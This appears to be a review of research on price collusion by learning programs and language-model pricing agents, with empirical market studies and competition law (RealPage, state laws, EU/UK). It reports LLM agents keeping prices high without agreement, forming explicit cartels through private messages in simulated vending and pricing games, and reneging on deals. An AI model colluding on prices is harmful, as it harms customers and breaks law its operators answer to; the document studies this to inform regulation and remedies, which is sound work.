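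Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two firms used different prompts. In the last case, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents impatient by rewriting the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price remained 1.69. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, leads the model to write more about it.

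They also tested GPT-4 in first-price auctions. In one prompt, they pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and in the other that higher bids win more often. Bidders with the first prompt made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, against 0.6 per cent with the second. After each auction, the bidders learned what bid they would have needed to win. The same information had moved Q-learning bidders almost to the competitive level, but it didn't have that effect on language models with the first prompt. They ran each prompt only 12 times, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

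### What the plans contained about price wars

Fish and colleagues used the notes to look for the cause of the high prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war. According to an automatic comparison of meanings, 221 of those were about avoiding one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's written reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer, so the researchers tested whether the agents' written plans affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with one sentence, such as advice against drastic price drops, erased its other notes and asked for a new price. Sentences like this raised prices by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while sentences that recommended undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in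 both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence prices, though the effect of one sentence is small and the test covered only periods 2 to 13.

Whether the agents punished price cuts is less clear. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' previous prices. When the rival's previous price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower on average with the profit prompt and 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues consider these results consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments in which agents responded more strongly to the rival's price under the prompt that produced higher prices.

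But such a punishment is too mild to deter much. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price, then one cuts its price to 1.66 and keeps it there. If the other followed the average pattern for the profit prompt, it would eventually lower its price by about 0.05. The first firm would then earn 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. The estimate may understate the reaction to a large cut, because it averages over price changes of all sizes. If it is roughly right, though, the agents were warning in their notes of price wars that their rivals would not have started. In Calvano and colleagues' terms, this would be closer to spurious than to genuine collusion.

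### Newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit gain was only about 43 per cent. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would have had a profit gain of almost 90 per cent, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between the firms. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4, but it still didn't price competitively. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers found that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also set high prices, to varying degrees.

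Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, so not every language model charges high prices with both prompts.

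### The form of the history and the answer

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how often the agent answers and what it receives. In their main market, the firms sell identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer, which makes high prices harder to maintain. As a benchmark, they let seven standard learning programs compete in all 28 possible pairs, including pairs of the same program. After 10 million periods, 25 of the pairs were at or near the competitive price.

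The clearest exception was a pair of programs that add a bonus to the estimates for rarely tried prices, like those Hansen, Misra and Pai had studied. This pair's prices stayed close to the maximum. Pairs settled within 10,000 periods when both programs used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, and typically needed about 600,000 when neither did.

Language models earned more than the slower programs because they adapted while their rivals were still experimenting. This advantage mostly disappeared against programs that calculated the profit from every price. So a seller whose competitors use slow software has good reason to switch to a language model, unless the cost of querying it exceeds the extra profit.

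What happens when both sellers switch depends on how they set the models up. Bichler and colleagues mainly compared two arrangements:

| | Posted prices | Price distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One price | A probability for each available price |
| How often | Every period | Every 25 periods, with prices drawn at random in between |
| History | Raw record, including the rival's prices | Summary of the agent's own profits |
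| Result when both firms use it | Prices stay high | Prices move towards the competitive level |

With the raw record, an agent can see that both firms have been charging a high price, and it keeps charging that price. With the summary, it sees mainly that some prices earned more than others. If a high price fails because the rival was cheaper, the agent shifts probability towards lower prices, and its rival does the same. Bichler and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with a simple program that keeps most of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to recently profitable prices and seldom tries higher ones. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

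The researchers also paired an agent that posted prices from the raw record with one that issued a new distribution every period and could not see its rival's prices. Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two sellers, whose prices are whole euros up to 10. The first agent posts 10 euros every day. The second finds that it makes a sale every day at 9, so it stays there. The first then drops to 8 for a day, takes the customer, and returns to 10 before the second has learned to charge less. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern *anchor-and-harvest*. It can keep both firms' prices above cost, although they never settle.

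The high price works much like the random high prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, because it lets the other seller charge more. A regulator who looked only for stable or matching prices would miss it.

### Markets with different agents

Real competitors may give their agents different goals and data, or use models from different companies. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several such differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made an agent patient or impatient by asking it to maximize profit over a long or short period. In another test, they gave one agent less access to its competitor's past prices. They measured how far prices ended up above the competitive level:

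| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two impatient | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient with a larger model, one patient with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

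The results for patience conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, whose impatient agents charged as much as the others. This is probably due to wording, since the prompt from Fish and colleagues still asked for profits over many periods and added only a preference for earlier profits, while Keppo and colleagues shortened the period that counted. The result for price data fits better with the other evidence, since agents with less information about their rivals also priced more competitively when both used summarized histories.

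Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with Q-learning disrupts collusion, because the Q-learning program can't interpret the other agent's signals. However, their runs lasted only 1,000 periods, and Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands to settle, even when paired with each other. The experiment therefore shows only early pricing, and prices might rise later.

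Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested a different kind of variety, between models from four companies. He extended the Q-learning market to four firms and gave every agent a shortened version of the profit prompt. He used each company's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. He set up eleven kinds of market: four in which all the firms used the same model, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four models. He ran each kind 20 times for 200 periods.

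| Model | Profit gain when all four firms used it | Rank by profit in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | None | 4 |

GPT-5 nano's lack of profit came from prices that drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away, not from competition. Its prices never settled, and two firms using it were enough to stop any market from settling.

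Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, though the market with all four was less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini started with the highest price and kept it high, so markets that included it were more collusive than one would expect from the models' results on their own. Claude started lower and cut its price when its rivals did, so markets that included it were less collusive than expected.

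Gemini raised prices across the market but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Economists call this *price leadership*. With Lee's demand formula, if three firms charge 2.00 and the fourth charges 2.05, the three earn 0.208 each and the fourth earns 0.178. That is still much more than the roughly 0.08 it would earn under competition. Once a market had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so its rivals risked little punishment.

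Both studies suggest that one model can keep prices high while another follows. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger DeepSeek model led and the smaller one followed, with prices almost as high as between models of equal size. Differences between models are therefore an unreliable protection for customers. Differences in goals and information look more promising, but Lee kept both the same for all firms, so his study did not test this.

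The two studies differ on how the number of firms affects prices. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were only 11 per cent above the competitive level with four patient agents. If four Claude firms in Lee's market all charged the same price, a profit gain of 79 per cent would put that price about a third above the competitive level. The tendency to price high evidently varies so much between models that a regulator can learn little from the number of firms alone.

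### Agreements made in messages

The agents in all these experiments could influence one another only through prices. When agents can also send messages, they can agree on a price outright. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described pricing games in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

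When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker. Sellers with the same costs might also charge identical prices under strong competition, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has seen pricing agreements in a longer game, Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, however, the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion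 when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Agents that agree on a price can still undercut it. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. But Opus 5 had the highest average balance at the end of the simulated year, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

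Messages let agents name a common price within a few rounds. Without messages, agents have to find one by watching each other, and this can fail, as it did in the GPT-5 nano markets, where prices never settled. Even with messages, keeping to the price still requires a threat of retaliation, or agents that don't take advantage of a rival's trust.

### Attempts to lower prices

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but the results are mixed. When Garra added a warning to the prompt, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini responds to instructions to avoid collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) used the same model, along with Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a market where firms choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it in that market, but an enforcement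 system outside the agents did.

That study builds on work by Lin and colleagues, who in 2024 let two firms run by language models produce two goods. The firms exchanged no messages, but each stopped making the good that its rival could make more cheaply. This is a harder case for a regulator, because customers lose a competitor but each good comes from the firm with the lower cost.

Asking a model whether it would collude cannot replace a ban. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude. It answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had already reached near-monopoly profits in their experiment.

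Garra also tried two remedies that don't depend on the prompt. One reduced each firm's profit by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging. It follows Joseph Harrington's model, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price but fixed fines leave it unchanged. The remedy brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. However, a court would need to estimate the competitive price to calculate such damages in a real market.

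The other remedy, adding a third seller that set its prices at random, had the strongest effect. With either prompt, prices fell below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. An authority could hardly operate such a seller for long, and prices below that benchmark may drive honest firms out of the market.

Rules about the agents' data might be easier to apply. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could lower prices by giving sellers' agents summaries of their own profits instead of their rivals' price histories. It would have to do this for every seller, because one agent with the full price history was enough to keep prices high in their mixed markets.

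## Evidence from human players and real markets

The experiments with Q-learning programs and language models compare prices with a theoretical competitive price. But people also learn to keep prices high without any agreement, so customers might be no better off if people set them. Finding out whether programs are worse for customers requires comparing them with people in the same market.

### People and programs in one market

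*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares pricing by people and by Q-learning programs in markets where two or three firms with no costs sell an identical product to 60 simulated customers. Each customer buys one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Werner first trained the programs against each other in simulations, then recruited 313 people. Most of them set prices for real money, and the rest received the profits that the programs earned. Each player took part in three games and never met the same person in more than one. After every round, a game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing, which gave players the same reason to care about later rounds as the programs, whose discount factor was 0.95.

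When two people competed, the average market price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, while two programs reached 3.97. With three people, the price rose from 1.57 to 2.40, which was not significantly different from the 2.26 reached by three programs. Programs therefore colluded more than people in markets with two firms, but in markets with three firms they colluded more only than beginners. The conclusion was the same when people played six games instead of three.

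The programs had far more practice than the people. A person who played all three games set 53 prices, while the two-firm programs were still choosing more than a third of their prices at random after 100 million rounds. Werner picked the programs' settings because they had produced the best program, as a firm might. Across all the settings he tried, 53 per cent of the strategies in three-firm markets charged the competitive price. But he reports that the comparison with people was much the same with other settings.

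The programs learned strategies that made price cuts unprofitable in 81 per cent of the two-firm simulations and 63 per cent of the three-firm ones. This is stronger evidence of punishment than the audit of the original experiment found. The simpler market may explain the difference, since each program in the two-firm version has only 216 cells to fill, compared with 3,375 in the original experiment.

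Werner also mixed people with programs that had finished learning. The average prices over all three games were:

| | No programs | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two firms** | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| **Three firms** | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference. With three, it seems to have lowered the price, though the evidence is weak.

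The program played a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if every firm had charged 4 in the previous round or every firm had charged 1, and otherwise it almost always charged 1. A person facing two such programs can exploit them by charging 3 when they charge 4, then charging 1 in the next round, when they punish her by dropping to 1. She earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100 a round, compared with 80 if she always charges 4. Against one program, the same strategy earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 she would get by always charging 4. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of players used this strategy in both kinds of market. When two people faced one program, both had to charge 4 to keep its price at 4, and most pairs never managed to.

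A different program might have had the opposite effect. Werner notes that Normann and Sternberg found higher prices in a simpler three-firm market when one firm used a tit-for-tat program, which copied what its rivals had just done.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this database to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. The suppliers disclose little about how the software works. According to a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*), the suppliers' promotional material describes programs that learn from past prices, sales and costs, and the suppliers say there that most stations let the programs set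 prices without human intervention.

Firms rarely reveal what pricing software they use or when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, looked for sudden changes in each station's behaviour. They measured how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017. A new manager could produce the same pattern at one station, but a change of manager is unlikely to explain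 it at so many stations in the same few months.

Comparing the margins of adopters and other stations can't isolate the software's effect, because owners don't adopt it at random. An owner might buy it because she is unusually ambitious, or because a nearby competitor has just closed, and either could raise her margins anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. They reasoned that head offices often subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. This method would give misleading results if a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software. However, in an earlier draft, they instead used the quality of local broadband, which a brand's policy shouldn't affect, and found similar, somewhat larger effects.

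Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 per cent. This alone doesn't point to weaker competition, because better forecasts can also raise prices. Suppose a kiosk with no competitors sells coffee that costs it 1 euro a cup to make. On nine days out of ten its 60 daily customers will pay up to 2 euros, and on the tenth, when there is a fair in town, up to 3. An owner who can't predict the fairs does best by charging 2 every day. A program that can predict them charges 3 on fair days, so the average price rises to 2.10 without any collusion.

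Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with a competitor in their postcode. If better forecasts were the whole explanation, margins should also have risen at stations without one. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent, compared with markets where no station adopted. Similarly, in Werner's two-firm markets, prices changed little when one firm used a program but came close to the monopoly level when both did.

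The direction of these results has been the same since the first draft, but their size has not. Assad and colleagues gave one set of figures in 2020, and a draft with three measures of behaviour instead of four, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gave another. The notice for a talk that Ershov gave at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, has a third figure for small markets:

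| Version | Share of stations adopting | Rise in adopters' margins | Rise where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | – | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 draft | 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary of the accepted paper | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| 2024 talk | – | – | 30% (two or three stations) |

The figure of 28 per cent is still cited; Bichler and colleagues attribute it to the published paper. The estimates depend on which stations the researchers count as adopters, so they are better evidence that margins rose than of exactly how much they rose.

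### Whether the stations' software learned to collude

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs needed time to learn. It is some of their best evidence, because if the software had raised prices just by reacting faster, as Brown and MacKay's model of online retailers would suggest, margins should have risen almost at once. But most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the rise covers only about half a year in a typical market.

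Where all the stations had adopted pricing programs, a station also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 draft, the more expensive of two stations became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting isn't profitable.

A quick cut isn't necessarily a punishment, though. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, argues that when a rival cuts its price, a firm will often cut its own just because a lower price is now the most profitable. He regards a response as strong evidence of collusion only if it costs the firm money in the short run. Checking this would require knowing how much petrol each station sold at each price, but the public database records only prices.

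The researchers also can't tell whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated prices by combining the stations' data, and the programs wouldn't have needed to learn about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to distinguish between these possibilities. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

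### Rules written by sellers

Much of the pricing software on online marketplaces doesn't learn. Werner cites a study by Calzolari and Hanspach of companies that supply such software to sellers on platforms like Amazon. Of these companies, 27 per cent claimed their software taught itself, while 44 per cent used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

Simple rules can still keep prices up. Leon Musolff studied sellers on Amazon who write their own rules for repricing software, and found that some of the rules periodically reset the price to a high level. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs them 10 euros, and each has a rule to undercut the other by 1 euro. If they start at 20 euros, they will soon be selling at close to cost. But if one seller changes her rule so that her price jumps back to 20 whenever it would fall below 14, the other seller's rule raises the price to 19, and both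 prices start falling again. The two prices now move between 13 and 20, so they stay at least 3 euros above cost.

These cycles look like the ones Klein's Q-learning programs produced, and again the seller who raises the price earns less than her competitor. But here a person devised the strategy and the software carried it out. The seller can also limit her loss by raising the price at night, when there are few customers.

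In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi found that sellers who used algorithms on Bol.com, a Dutch online marketplace, could push prices either up or down. Prices were particularly high where two such sellers competed and there were few other sellers. Werner also notes that market outcomes on Bol.com depended on the exact number of algorithms. As in Germany, the researchers could see the prices but not the software, so the high prices could have come from learning or from rules like those on Amazon.

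### Rental software and shared data

American landlords often use software that recommends rents. Some of it has drawn on private data from competing landlords, the practice at the centre of the tenants' lawsuits. Unlike the petrol researchers, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim could find out directly which property managers had adopted such software.

They found evidence of both benefits and harm. Buildings that used the software raised rents more when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which is consistent with better forecasts. But rents also tended to be higher where more of the landlords used the software, which suggests coordination. Harrington's test relies on the same pattern and has the same weakness, since landlords may adopt the software sooner in cities where rents are about to rise for other reasons. If the software did coordinate rents, it was probably because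 rivals shared a supplier and its data, so this would not be evidence that separate programs had learned to collude.

The petrol and rental studies provide little evidence about software that uses only public information. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2025) say in *ICLE Comments on Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that reputable suppliers deliberately avoid passing confidential data between competitors. They write for a policy centre that has filed court briefs supporting the defendants in two cases about hotel software, and hotels are also their main example.

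Manne and colleagues argue that pricing software amplifies a market's existing tendency toward collusion or competition. In their view, people could already collude without an agreement where a few sellers offered similar products, and faster repricing usually strengthens competition elsewhere. The German results partly support this, since the largest increases occurred in small local markets for a nearly identical product with public prices. But if two stations competed when people set the prices and stopped competing when software did, the software caused the harm, even if the market made it possible.

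### What market data can't show

Researchers have not yet documented a real market in which independent programs clearly learned to collude on their own. The German petrol market is the closest candidate. The Amazon sellers used rules that people had written, the landlords may have coordinated through shared data, and nobody outside the firms knows what kind of software set the high prices on Bol.com.

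This evidence does not show that learned collusion is rare. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning, the method in most of the simulations. But Werner cites researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, who reported that a pricing program based on a form of Q-learning did better than the company's earlier methods. Other firms may use similar programs without disclosing it. If two of these programs learned to keep prices high, outsiders would see only high prices, which could also come from rising costs or strong demand.

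Researchers can't use a database of petrol prices to run the tests they ran on simulated programs, such as forcing a price cut or inspecting a program's table. The software companies could run such tests on their own programs, but they have little reason to publish the results.

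## What competition law covers and how algorithms can be audited

A competition authority can order a firm to hand over software and sales records that researchers never see. But it normally has to suspect a breach of the law first, and charging a high price is not usually a breach. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and also *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. UK law has a similar prohibition. Under all three laws, the authority has to show that the firms reached some kind of understanding.

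The law's idea of collusion therefore differs from economists'. If the two kiosk owners meet and agree to charge 3 euros, they have broken the law, even if one undercuts the other the next morning. If each keeps her price at 3 euros only because she expects the other to match a cut, they have not broken it, although their customers pay the same price.

There are practical reasons for this distinction. A kiosk owner can hardly help noticing her neighbour's price, and the European Court of Justice has accepted since the 1970s that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. A court can order the owners to stop meeting, but it is hard to say how they should set prices without considering each other. Donald Turner, who later ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that a court couldn't sensibly order firms to set prices as if their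 competitors would never react.

### Who has to agree

Software makes little legal difference when people have made the agreement themselves. Trod and GB eye, which sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK website, agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in August 2016 that they had broken the law, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Trod agreed to pay a fine of £163,371, and GB eye, which had reported the arrangement, paid nothing.

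An understanding between competitors is harder to prove when they deal only with a shared supplier. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Eturas, which ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agents, sent them a message through the system about limiting discounts to 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the limit. The European Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that travel agents who knew about the message could be liable even without an explicit agreement, but could escape liability by, for example, publicly objecting.

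Now suppose each kiosk owner buys her own learning program, sets it to maximize profit and never contacts the other. If the programs settle at 3 euros, no person has agreed to anything. In American federal court, a plaintiff claiming conspiracy generally has to state facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains. The owners here did act independently, so a court could find a conspiracy only by treating the programs' reactions to each other as an agreement, which would go far beyond the existing cases.

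Agents that exchange messages fall in between. The language models in Anthropic's pricing games explicitly agreed on minimum prices, but their owners might not know about such an agreement. In the EU, not knowing would be a weak defence for a firm that deployed such an agent, because the European Commission treats a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee.

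### RealPage

The most important American case concerns RealPage, a supplier shared by competing landlords and the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential data, such as signed leases and renewal offers, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleged that landlords, by adopting software they knew would align their prices, had agreed to align them. Finally, it accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software.

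Part of the evidence was that the software calculated a minimum and a maximum rent from competitors' data, and allowed its recommendations to exceed the maximum but not to fall below the minimum. The government also alleged that RealPage and the landlords had said a rising tide would lift all ships. Remarks like this help to prove an understanding, but Q-learning programs don't produce them.

RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no damages. The main terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) are:

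| Subject | Restriction on RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | It may use a landlord's own data and public data, but in general not other landlords' confidential data |
| Training its models | It may use other landlords' confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local patterns | Its three existing models may not use such data to identify effects in any area smaller than a state, and other models may not go below the national level |
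| Minimum and maximum rents | Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the minimum by as much as they exceed the maximum |
| Accepting recommendations | It may not reward landlords for accepting them or make them harder to reject |
| Meetings of landlords | It may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on confidential data |

One of the small exceptions lets a new building without two years of rental history use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if its own owner has nothing comparable. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four. In that time, the government can inspect RealPage's code and its documents on how the models learn, whereas the economists who studied German petrol stations had to use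 prices to guess what the code did and how it learned.

The settlement treats advertised rents as public, along with any rent a landlord quotes to someone who reasonably claims to be looking for an apartment. RealPage can therefore still use competitors' current asking prices. The programs in the original Q-learning experiment received no other information about their rivals. Bisnow, a property news site, judged that the settlement mostly formalized existing restrictions and fell well short of the ban critics wanted. The settlement addresses pooled confidential data and would do little about separate programs that learn from public prices.

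A proposed settlement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, goes further in one respect. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would forbid Willow Bridge to agree with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. Harrington's test for shared software is designed to detect this kind of agreement. Willow Bridge could still choose RealPage's software by itself, as long as the software complied with RealPage's settlement.

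Other claims continue. In July 2026, tenants' lawyers announced proposed settlements worth $359.9 million (PR Newswire, *Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld Announce Proposed Class Action Settlements*, 2026). *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in May a federal judge allowed New Jersey's claims against RealPage and most of the landlords to proceed, because the state alleges that all but one had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled its March 2027 trial date (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026). These cases have produced many settlements but no trial yet, so the rulings so far show that such claims can go ahead, but not that they would succeed.

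### New laws in American states

Several states have written laws specifically about pricing software. The three below differ mainly in whether they require an agreement and which data they cover:

| Law | Takes effect | What it forbids | Data covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | 1 January 2026 | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm to follow its recommendations | Competitors' data |
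| New York, S.7882 | 15 December 2025, but a court has partly blocked it | Setting rents on the advice of software that combines landlords' data, or helping landlords agree not to compete | Public and nonpublic |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | 1 July 2027 | Paying for a service that coordinates rents, or providing one | Mainly nonpublic |

California's law applies to every industry. According to Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*, it covers any method that at least two people use and that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price." Two kiosk owners who subscribe to the same pricing service might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if they used it as part of a conspiracy or coerced someone. An early draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators removed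 the ban. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law does not affect a firm that uses only its own software.

A procedural change may have the widest effect. Plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should survive long enough for plaintiffs to obtain the defendants' documents and software. They still have to prove an agreement to win.

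New York took a more radical approach and declared certain uses of software to be unlawful agreements. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". In theory, the law could apply even if the software used only old, publicly available rents, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). The law therefore comes closer than California's to covering software that learns from public prices, at least when a landlord gets the software from a supplier.

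RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing the provision against landlords. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), her main concern was that the provision did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data, so it would have stopped a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who collected advertised rents and analysed them with software.

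The judge called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), and it isn't final. The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request. The order doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing under the provision, and the ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. But if other courts follow the same reasoning, states will struggle to restrict recommendations based on public prices, even if those recommendations prove very harmful.

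New Jersey's law may be easier to defend because it focuses on competitors' nonpublic data and on parallel pricing. But the definition of nonpublic data varies. New Jersey treats data as nonpublic if they are not available free of charge, while under the proposed Willow Bridge settlement, a subscription fee alone does not make data nonpublic. A landlord who buys a database of rents could therefore be using nonpublic data under New Jersey's law but public data under the settlement.

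### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply the existing rules to software. Firms cannot avoid liability by saying that an algorithm chose their prices, and competitors who pass sensitive data through a shared pricing tool may be colluding. The guidelines still require an agreement or concerted practice. A senior Commission official said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way, and Poland's competition authority is looking into banks and drug wholesalers.

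In 2026 the CMA warned in a blog post that AI could make collusion between competitors more likely. The post described four ways this could happen: software carries out explicit agreements, rivals share data or delegate their pricing through a common hub, algorithms soften competition by reacting predictably, or AI systems learn to coordinate on their own. In a separate paper, the CMA used the term *agentic collusion* for interactions between competing firms' AI agents that reduce competitive pressure. In February it opened a hub-and-spoke investigation into hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data provider.

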